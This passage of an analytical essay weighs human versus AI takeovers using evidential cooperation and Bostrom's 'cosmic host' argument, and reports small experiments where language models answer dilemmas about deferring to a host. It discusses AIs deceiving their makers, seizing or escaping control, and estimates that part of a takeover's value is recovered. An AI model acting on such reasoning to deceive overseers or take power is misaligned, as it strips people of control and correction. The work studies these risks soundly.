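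His positive argument uses an admittedly implausible strategy for building an AI. A civilization simulates a planet like its own and keeps restarting the simulation until intelligent life evolves. When the simulated people are slightly less mature than their makers, the makers show them the real world and hand over control. The simulated people would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than their makers, and an ecological collapse could not kill them. If every civilization did this, each would give up its home and receive another civilization's. That seems better for everyone than each running a 10% risk of extinction.

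However, selfish civilizations would accept a new home and keep the old one as well. The researcher proposed releasing only civilizations that would themselves hand over control in the same position. The makers could test this by simulating individuals and groups making revealing choices. For humans, he thought, this might never require simulating more than 100,000 people at once. If only one civilization in ten passed, the makers would need about ten attempts and ten times as much computing power.

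An updateless agent has a reason to take part, and the researcher thought a causal decision theorist should find a similar argument persuasive. We can't tell whether we are running the test or taking it, and if we are taking it, we get out of the simulation by being willing to hand over control. This works only if the simulators can judge our intentions accurately and a selfish civilization can't fake niceness.

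One commenter raised another difficulty. Choosing a civilization that would hand control to just anybody is equivalent to choosing at random, so each side must pick partners who are themselves careful about whom they pick. Each must also predict this without simulating everything the other would do. The commenter thought this might be as hard as aligning an AI. The researcher replied that anyone able to rerun evolution could test the aliens under many conditions, and perhaps recruit some of them to explain the rest.

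Another commenter distinguished successors that are directly good, because they do things we value here, from those that are indirectly good, because handing over to them is linked to aligned AIs gaining control elsewhere. The researcher was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind, which ECL could produce. The same commenter worried about counting one intuition twice. Someone might feel that we should treat aliens as we would want them to treat us, build that feeling into their values, and then add a decision theory that recommends the same kindness. The researcher partly agreed, because if decision theory turned out to explain the feeling, the feeling would be weaker evidence about values. An impartial observer who already counts the welfare of aliens and artificial minds should be similarly cautious about adding a large bonus for ECL.

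His guess, if forced to make one, was that unaligned AIs' own moral worth would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align them, but he said that more thought could change this estimate to 0% or above 90%. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because people who stay in control can keep thinking before they do anything irreversible.

This argument offers little reassurance about an AI takeover. It applies to an AI that people choose, after testing, from something close to the range of civilizations that includes ours. The AIs that companies now build didn't evolve in a society, and nobody would have chosen the one that took over. Seizing control from its makers is also poor evidence that an AI would be willing to give control up. It might still do well on the part of the test that concerns other powerful agents, if it betrayed its makers only because they were weak.

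### Does it matter which human wins?

ECL applies more easily to other people's values than to an AI's, because we know from those people that minds like ours can come to hold their values. Finnveden argues that someone who accepts ECL should care somewhat less about which universe-wide values win a struggle for influence.

His example has two factions, A and B. A supporter of A can spend resources either on beating B or on something both factions want, such as preventing a catastrophe. On some distant planet, a supporter of B probably faces the same choice with the roles reversed. If the supporter of A chooses the shared goal, that is evidence that the supporter of B will too, which helps A on that planet.

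An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on the strength of the evidence. Suppose fighting is worth 10 to one's own faction and −10 to the other, while the common good is worth 6 to both. Let *r* be how strongly a choice is evidence about what the other faction's supporters choose, relative to how strongly it is evidence about what one's own faction's supporters choose, and assume that the factions are equally common across the universe. Choosing the common good loses 4 on the planets where one's own faction is choosing. It gains 16*r* on the planets where the rival faction is choosing, because the rivals there provide 6 instead of taking 10. Cooperation is therefore better when *r* is above 0.25.

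Finnveden estimates that *r* is at least 0.1, so he would put at least a tenth as much weight on those other values as on his own. He reached this estimate by considering longtermists who want to fill the future with good things and longtermists who mainly want to prevent suffering, two groups whose members have thought about ECL in similar ways. The estimate averages over his uncertainty about whether people correlate mainly with those who share their values.

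A would-be dictator differs greatly from that example. Finnveden limits the argument to values that are compatible with good decision-theoretic reasoning, and thinks it has little practical importance at present. He doesn't think the struggles that could shape the future, such as those between AI companies or between the United States and China, look like conflicts between universe-wide values. Most plots to seize power probably aren't such conflicts either.

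ECL also gives idealists who take it seriously a reason not to seize power. Finnveden thinks it should soften the motives of someone interested in "personally acquiring power for impartial ends", because taking power for one's own ideals is evidence that people with other ideals will do the same elsewhere. So a human who seizes power, even an idealist, is less likely than other idealists to have taken ECL seriously, and less likely to use the galaxies he controls for anyone else's values.

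Civilizations with purely local values have a *c*(*i*) of zero in Finnveden's model, so letting a selfish ruler have his way gains nothing through evidential cooperation. His reign may still have some value in itself, for example if his subjects live well.

### Comparing four kinds of ruler

These considerations suggest that what matters for ECL is whether the ruler's goals are universe-wide or local, more than whether the ruler is human. Finnveden doesn't make this comparison, but his model implies something like it. His formula for the weight of a random civilization, *f* + (1 − *f*) × (*b*/*a*), adds a share of the gap between that civilization's values and ours. For a single ruler who creates value *v* per unit of space and whose goals have ECL weight *w*, the analogous total is

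*v* + (1 − *v*) × *w*.

The table reuses the invented values of 0.4 for a human ruler and 0.2 for an AI. Its weights are Finnveden's lower limit of 0.1 for an idealistic human ruler and an invented 0.05 for an AI with universe-wide goals.

| Who takes over | Value without ECL | Weight from ECL | Value with ECL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealistic human ruler | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Selfish human ruler | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
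| AI with universe-wide goals | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| AI with local goals | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

With these figures, ECL changes the scores but not their order. The AI with universe-wide goals would need a weight of 0.25 to match the selfish ruler's score. That is below 0.5, which Finnveden would find surprising, but well above what his doubts about AI minds suggest. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate much more with those who share their values, both weights shrink towards zero and the last column approaches the first.

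Giving both human rulers the same starting value isolates the effect of ECL, but it favors the idealist. His universe-wide goals could include making every mind obey his creed, and he might use space far worse than a selfish ruler who wanted only a palace. If the idealist's starting value were below about 0.33, an ECL bonus at a weight of 0.1 wouldn't raise his value to the selfish ruler's 0.40.

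A goal also gets weight only if enough distant agents share it. Finnveden notes, in a different context, that a person's influence in support of a value is proportional to the number of agents who hold it, adjusted for their power, times their average correlation with that person. If an AI wanted something that almost no other AI wanted, hardly any distant agents would be grateful to see it achieved. A goal that many AIs acquire in training would get more weight.

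Aliens within reach complicate the comparison, because an AI with universe-wide goals has the strongest reason to take every galaxy. In the earlier example, an AI that stayed at home, as one with local goals might, scored 0.59 because aliens used most of the space. An AI that takes everything and scores 0.2 without ECL would need an ECL weight of about 0.49 to match that. But ECL also raises the value of what the aliens do. If it closed a third of the gap between their values and ours, the value they create per unit of space would rise from 0.7 to 0.8. The AI that takes everything would then need a weight of about 0.59, which is above Finnveden's figure of one half.

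### Making a misaligned AI better for others

The ranking is useful only to someone who can make one kind of takeover less likely by making the other more likely, and few people can. Developers can act more directly by training AIs to treat other civilizations well if they do take over. Besides giving AIs porous values and training them against spite and rash commitments, Finnveden suggests making them willing to compromise and sympathetic to ECL.

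The case for such work doesn't depend on whether our choices are evidence about AIs' choices, which is the weakest step in the argument that an AI's success is partly good. The work also benefits evolved aliens, with whom the case for cooperation is stronger. His estimate that ECL makes this work 1.5 to 10 times as valuable counts only the benefits to them. Including misaligned AIs would at most double the value, because he expects them to control at most about as many civilizations as evolved aliens do, and the reason to cooperate with them is weaker.

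A rough estimate suggests how this work might compare with preventing takeover. Suppose a well-trained AI takes over and gives 1% of its territory to distant civilizations, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their share. They gain 0.1 on the scale used above. Finnveden's weights make that gain worth 0.018 to us without ECL (a weight of 0.18) and 0.045 with ECL (a weight of 0.45). The latter is slightly more than the 0.04 that ECL adds to the AI's whole success in the table. If the chance of an AI takeover is 30%, the training is worth about 0.014 in expectation with ECL. Lowering that chance by 1.7 percentage points would be worth the same if a future under good human control is worth 1 and an AI takeover 0.2. The estimate assumes that the training works, that its effects survive the failure of alignment, and that the AI wouldn't have shared anything without the training.

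One forum writer argues that such training may be feasible. The field aims at human control partly because that seems much easier than making AIs good, but some traits that lead to good outcomes may be about as easy to train as obedience. Developers could try several low-effort measures in the hope that one lasts.

Suffering may deserve special attention because agents with very different ideas of a good future may agree that it is bad. In an example from Finnveden, ten times as many agents share a person's view of suffering as share that person's vision of a good future, but they correlate with the person half as much on average. ECL then makes reducing suffering five times as important relative to pursuing the vision. An AI indifferent to suffering could cause a great deal of it, because pain may be an efficient way to control the worker minds it builds. Training AIs to avoid causing suffering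 would please many distant agents, whatever else they wanted.

A cooperative AI may not help the people on Earth. One commenter considered the possibility that humans and AIs would both conclude, after long reflection, that they should have selfish values but cooperate with other strong agents. AIs in control would then cooperate with one another and with powerful aliens, and humans would get nothing. Finnveden notes that an AI sympathetic to ECL might still leave humanity a utopia the size of a solar system, but only if somebody far away particularly wanted it, as with acausal trade.

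Teaching AIs about ECL early could also do harm, because an AI that learned too much about distant civilizations might lose its reason to cooperate with them. Finnveden suggests it might be better to keep early AIs from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent. But he adds that ECL could discourage rash commitments.

Finnveden is least sure about training designed to please distant misaligned AIs. Developers could in principle train an AI so that, if it escaped control, it would pursue goals that many other misaligned AIs would approve of. Humanity may soon have an unusual chance to help or harm such AIs, because it is building AI quickly and might fail to align it. But nobody knows which goals those AIs have, and he finds it very hard to tell whether a given change would do good or harm.

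## Bostrom's argument from the norms of older civilizations

Evidential cooperation gives a ruler on Earth reason to help distant agents who think alike. Nick Bostrom suggests that a new power has a different reason to restrain itself, because older and far stronger civilizations may already have rules. Bostrom (2024) makes this argument in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in bullet points that hedges many claims with "may" or "might". He advises people who will decide what kind of superintelligence to build, and he doesn't discuss a human takeover.

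### Why there is probably a cosmic host

The cosmic host is the being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale, including in any other universes. It might consist of galactic civilizations, superintelligences, the people running a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because one could exist in several ways. The very large universe that evidential cooperation requires would probably contain one. If we live in a simulation, whoever runs it could be the host. Religious believers have their own reasons to think a host exists. Even if all of these arguments fail, a superintelligence that humans build later could become a host.

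The host might not control our region, either because it is too far away or because simulators prefer not to interfere. Bostrom compares such simulators to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would not inject the child with a serum to guarantee it. The host could still care about what happens here, either out of concern for the inhabitants or because one member expects another to respond to what we do. It could also influence us through acausal agreements.

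A superintelligence would greatly increase the host's influence here, because it could work out what the host wants and would have the power to carry it out. Bostrom therefore suggests that the host may want us to build one. A cooperative AI would be a useful trading partner even if its goals differed from the host's, but the host might not welcome a quarrelsome one.

### Reasons to comply

A newcomer has a prudential reason to respect cosmic norms if its interests depend on whether it does. This reason could motivate even a human ruler with purely local values, since a simulator could destroy his palace and a civilization that arrived later could take it.

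The strength of the reason depends on how well he can guess what the host wants. Suppose obeying a presumed norm against expansion would lose him 1% of everything he values, while angering a simulator would lose him all of it. If he sees a 3% chance that the simulator punishes expansion, obeying looks worthwhile. If he also sees a 2.5% chance that it punishes rulers who fail to expand, obeying lowers his risk by only half a percentage point, which is worth less than the 1% he gives up.

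Bostrom's moral reasons for following cosmic norms would apply even without punishment. Those norms, or an idealized version of them, might be part of what morality consists of. Ordinary consideration for others might also require deference. If the other passengers in a sleeping compartment want the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. Similarly, a visitor follows house rules that seem odd, and an immigrant obeys even mildly harmful laws when nobody is watching. If there are objective moral truths, Bostrom sees no reason to expect humans to be better at finding them than the average member of the host, which knows far more than we do about nearly everything else.

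He therefore warns against caring only about humans and other earthly beings, and against insisting that our own norms prevail at all costs. He compares the first attitude to a selfish person's and the second to that of someone who tramples on social norms because they feel sure of their convictions. Either would arguably be worse in us, given how far we rank below the host. A newcomer might be allowed to use part of the host's territory as it likes and to have some say in the norms, but it shouldn't decide for itself how much territory or influence it gets. The host might count one vote per civilization or one per joule, and we shouldn't insist on whichever rule we think fairest.

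### Two bad newcomers

Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as one that cooperates widely, doesn't push its own interests too hard and avoids illegitimate means. He adds that the norms of older civilizations may cover the path to superintelligence as well as the result. An AI that deceived its makers and a person who overthrew everybody else would then both do badly, since each would impose its own interests on others who couldn't stop it. If the norms also protect weak beings, a ruler who oppressed billions of people would violate them more than an AI that left those people in peace, but less than an AI that killed them.

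Bostrom thinks the host probably cares less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is. An AI's cooperativeness could depend on its decision theory and on how easily its goals can be satisfied. Human goals seem easy to satisfy, since for most of us each extra galaxy matters less than the last. If AIs that escape their makers' control tend to want unlimited resources, the host might prefer that alignment succeed. A human ruler with ordinary appetites would share some of this advantage.

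The advantage could reverse, however. Bostrom allows that alignment might go wrong in the same direction everywhere, so that every failed project produces an AI with the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might welcome a misaligned AI that took over here because it shared their goal, however many resources it wanted.

A human ruler could also disappoint the host by preventing superintelligence from ever being built. Bostrom thinks the host would probably dislike anything that greatly raised the chance of that outcome, and he worries that a regime using AI for censorship and lie detection could freeze society permanently. A dictator who feared being replaced might ban any system more capable than the ones that had put him in power. A takeover by a superintelligent AI would not carry this risk, because superintelligence would already exist.

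### Who would find and follow the norms

Bostrom expects superintelligent AIs to be better than we are at working out cosmic norms and the reasons for them. He expects such AIs to comply if the reasons are prudential. If the reasons are moral, a misaligned AI may understand them and still not comply, because it may have no moral motives. Some prudential reasons also depend on uncertainty that might not last. For example, an AI that behaved well in case it was in a simulation would lose that reason if it became sure that it wasn't.

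As with acausal trade, a human ruler could ask his AIs about these norms but might not accept the answer. Someone who has seized the world is unusually likely to have the arrogance that Bostrom warns against. Religion might make the idea easier to accept. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) treats the host as something that functions as God, and claims it is incoherent to trust in a superhuman future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. A pious dictator might agree, but he would probably think he already knew what God wanted. I expect the AI to follow norms backed by rewards and punishments more reliably than the ruler would. The ruler might be better at following norms backed only by morality, because he might have a conscience.

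Neither human nor AI rulers could consult the cosmic host directly. Bostrom suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or beings with a different evolutionary history, would judge a question, and keeping resources uncommitted until we know more. *Schelling Goodness and Shared Morality as a Goal* describes a more exact method, named after Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking. In this thought experiment, each mind in a very diverse population from successful civilizations must call some behaviour good or bad, and tries to give the same answer as the rest. The essay claims that they would call stealing bad, which is different from claiming that stealing is bad.

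A commenter who uses AI agents to write software doubted the example, because the commenter constantly shuts down agents that go wrong and takes back their resources. The commenter suggested that a civilization of countless agents serving one superintelligence that had conquered its planet might do the same and see nothing wrong with it. The essay's author replied that an agent shouldn't count as separate if something else constantly takes control of what it produces, so taking from it isn't stealing.

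The commenter's imaginary civilization is much like the one an AI takeover would create. If many of the older civilizations began that way, they might not disapprove of a newcomer that did too. The essay also suggests that successful civilizations would approve of smaller groups keeping some of their own moral ideas rather than having them all dictated from above. Such a norm would count against both a ruler who forced one person's will on everyone and complete obedience to the host.

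### What the argument assumes

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, from March 2026, sets out the argument as a ladder of assumptions, each depending on the ones before it:

1. Rationality is a useful starting point for thinking about aliens and superintelligent AIs.
2. At least some advanced civilizations can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
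4. Some of those preferences bind us morally or give us prudential reasons.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

The five assumptions together are less likely to be true than any one of them alone. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third.

The post casts doubt on several of them. Octopuses are clever and have dexterous arms but never developed anything like our technology, so other intelligent species may not reason or build as we do. Advanced civilizations might also hide from one another or have no interest in others. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that some might lie dormant for billions of years until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. These civilizations might wake to find that the host had agreed on norms they reject.

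The post also describes ways norms could form, which would affect what the norms require. Civilizations that meet could develop norms through repeated dealings, but each could check only what happened near the border. These norms might restrain a ruler's fleets without protecting his subjects, who live far from the border. Strong civilizations could instead shape weaker ones without governing them, as great powers do on Earth, and the resulting rules would probably suit the strong. Civilizations that never meet would have to settle on similar policies by predicting one another. The post considers this the most speculative mechanism because it depends on the civilizations being alike.

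It still offers some norms that cooperative civilizations might share: keeping their beliefs accurate, giving some weight to every being that can be harmed, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, compromising with others whose decisions are linked to their own, and avoiding irreversible choices. Any takeover, human or AI, breaks the last norm, since a takeover by definition gives somebody lasting control.

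### Tests on language models

*ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, by the same researcher as the March 2026 post, tested whether present-day AI models would side with a cosmic host. The first step was to write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Language models played six delegates, who proposed amendments to 37 clauses modelled on an early constitution from the AI company Anthropic. Five delegates represented established traditions in ethics and the sixth spoke for the host, according to *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*. Another model merged the amendments into one document, once assuming a 10% chance that the host exists and once assuming a 90% chance.

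The researcher then had models write 30 dilemmas inspired by science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories. In each, the model under test chose between answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's presumed wishes. It answered first without a constitution and then with one in its prompt.

Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's answer 18% of the time, compared with 3–7% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and 0–11% for two of OpenAI's GPT models. Gemini's share rose by 17 points to 35% with the 90% constitution and fell by 15 points with the 10% version. Under the 90% constitution, Claude Opus 4.6's share changed by only 3 points, and GPT-5.1 chose the host's answer less often. The Claude models mostly favoured human welfare, while the GPT models mostly favoured reducing suffering.

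Another constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept only the idea of choosing policies that agents in general could adopt. It shifted Gemini even more, by 25 points. The researcher takes this as a sign that Gemini was responding to the reasoning and not just to the cosmic vocabulary. But this constitution also dropped the rule that preventing severe suffering comes first. That rule had pushed several models away from the host in a dilemma where trillions of simulated beings suffered, so removing it may explain part of the shift.

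These effects are small. Most results come from three runs, and 17 points is about five dilemmas out of 30. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and its successor moved only 12 points under the 90% constitution. Longer reasoning seemed to bring Gemini closer to the host but one version of the open model Qwen further from it, so this doesn't support the idea that better reasoning leads to the host. The researcher also concedes that the models may have been matching patterns from fiction. The tests measure how prompted models answer stories, so they are not good evidence of what a superintelligence that had seized power would do.

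The researcher also had models discuss Bostrom's paper with one another, and they criticized it better than they defended it. In one discussion between two copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the copy told to be slightly more sympathetic to the host had mostly conceded to the critic by the 24th turn. One criticism was that deferring to a cosmic host is a way of avoiding politics. Gemini pointed out that an AI trained to defer to the host would be vulnerable to anyone who could impersonate it. A would-be dictator could exploit this weakness by claiming to speak for the host and asking such an AI for help.

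### Whether the strongest have any authority

Bostrom accepts that the host could be anywhere from completely unified to in open conflict. He suggests that a good citizen could help settle its conflicts, much as neutral countries provide humanitarian aid and propose peace terms. But a newcomer that doesn't know which side is stronger has little prudential reason to please either.

The norms could also be terrible. Bostrom's examples involve an open window, odd house rules and mildly harmful laws, but a guest has no obligation to join in if the host is torturing someone. Consideration for others therefore supports only limited deference to the norms.

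Greater knowledge doesn't settle the matter either, because a superintelligence that wants only paperclips could understand ethics perfectly and ignore it. Membership in the host also depends on having preferences that prevail, not on having the best judgment. If many members got there by seizing power, their success is some evidence of bad values, as Davidson argues about takeovers on Earth.

After a human takeover, the ruler's preferences would prevail on Earth, but his subjects wouldn't be obliged to share them. It is hard to see why prevailing over a larger region would give the host's preferences more moral authority. Bostrom could reply that we are bound by an idealized version of the norms, or by respect for what other beings want. On either answer, though, the host's power is irrelevant to the moral argument. The wishes of weak aliens and of a ruler's subjects would then count too,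 and anyone who took over Earth would have as much reason to respect them as the host's.
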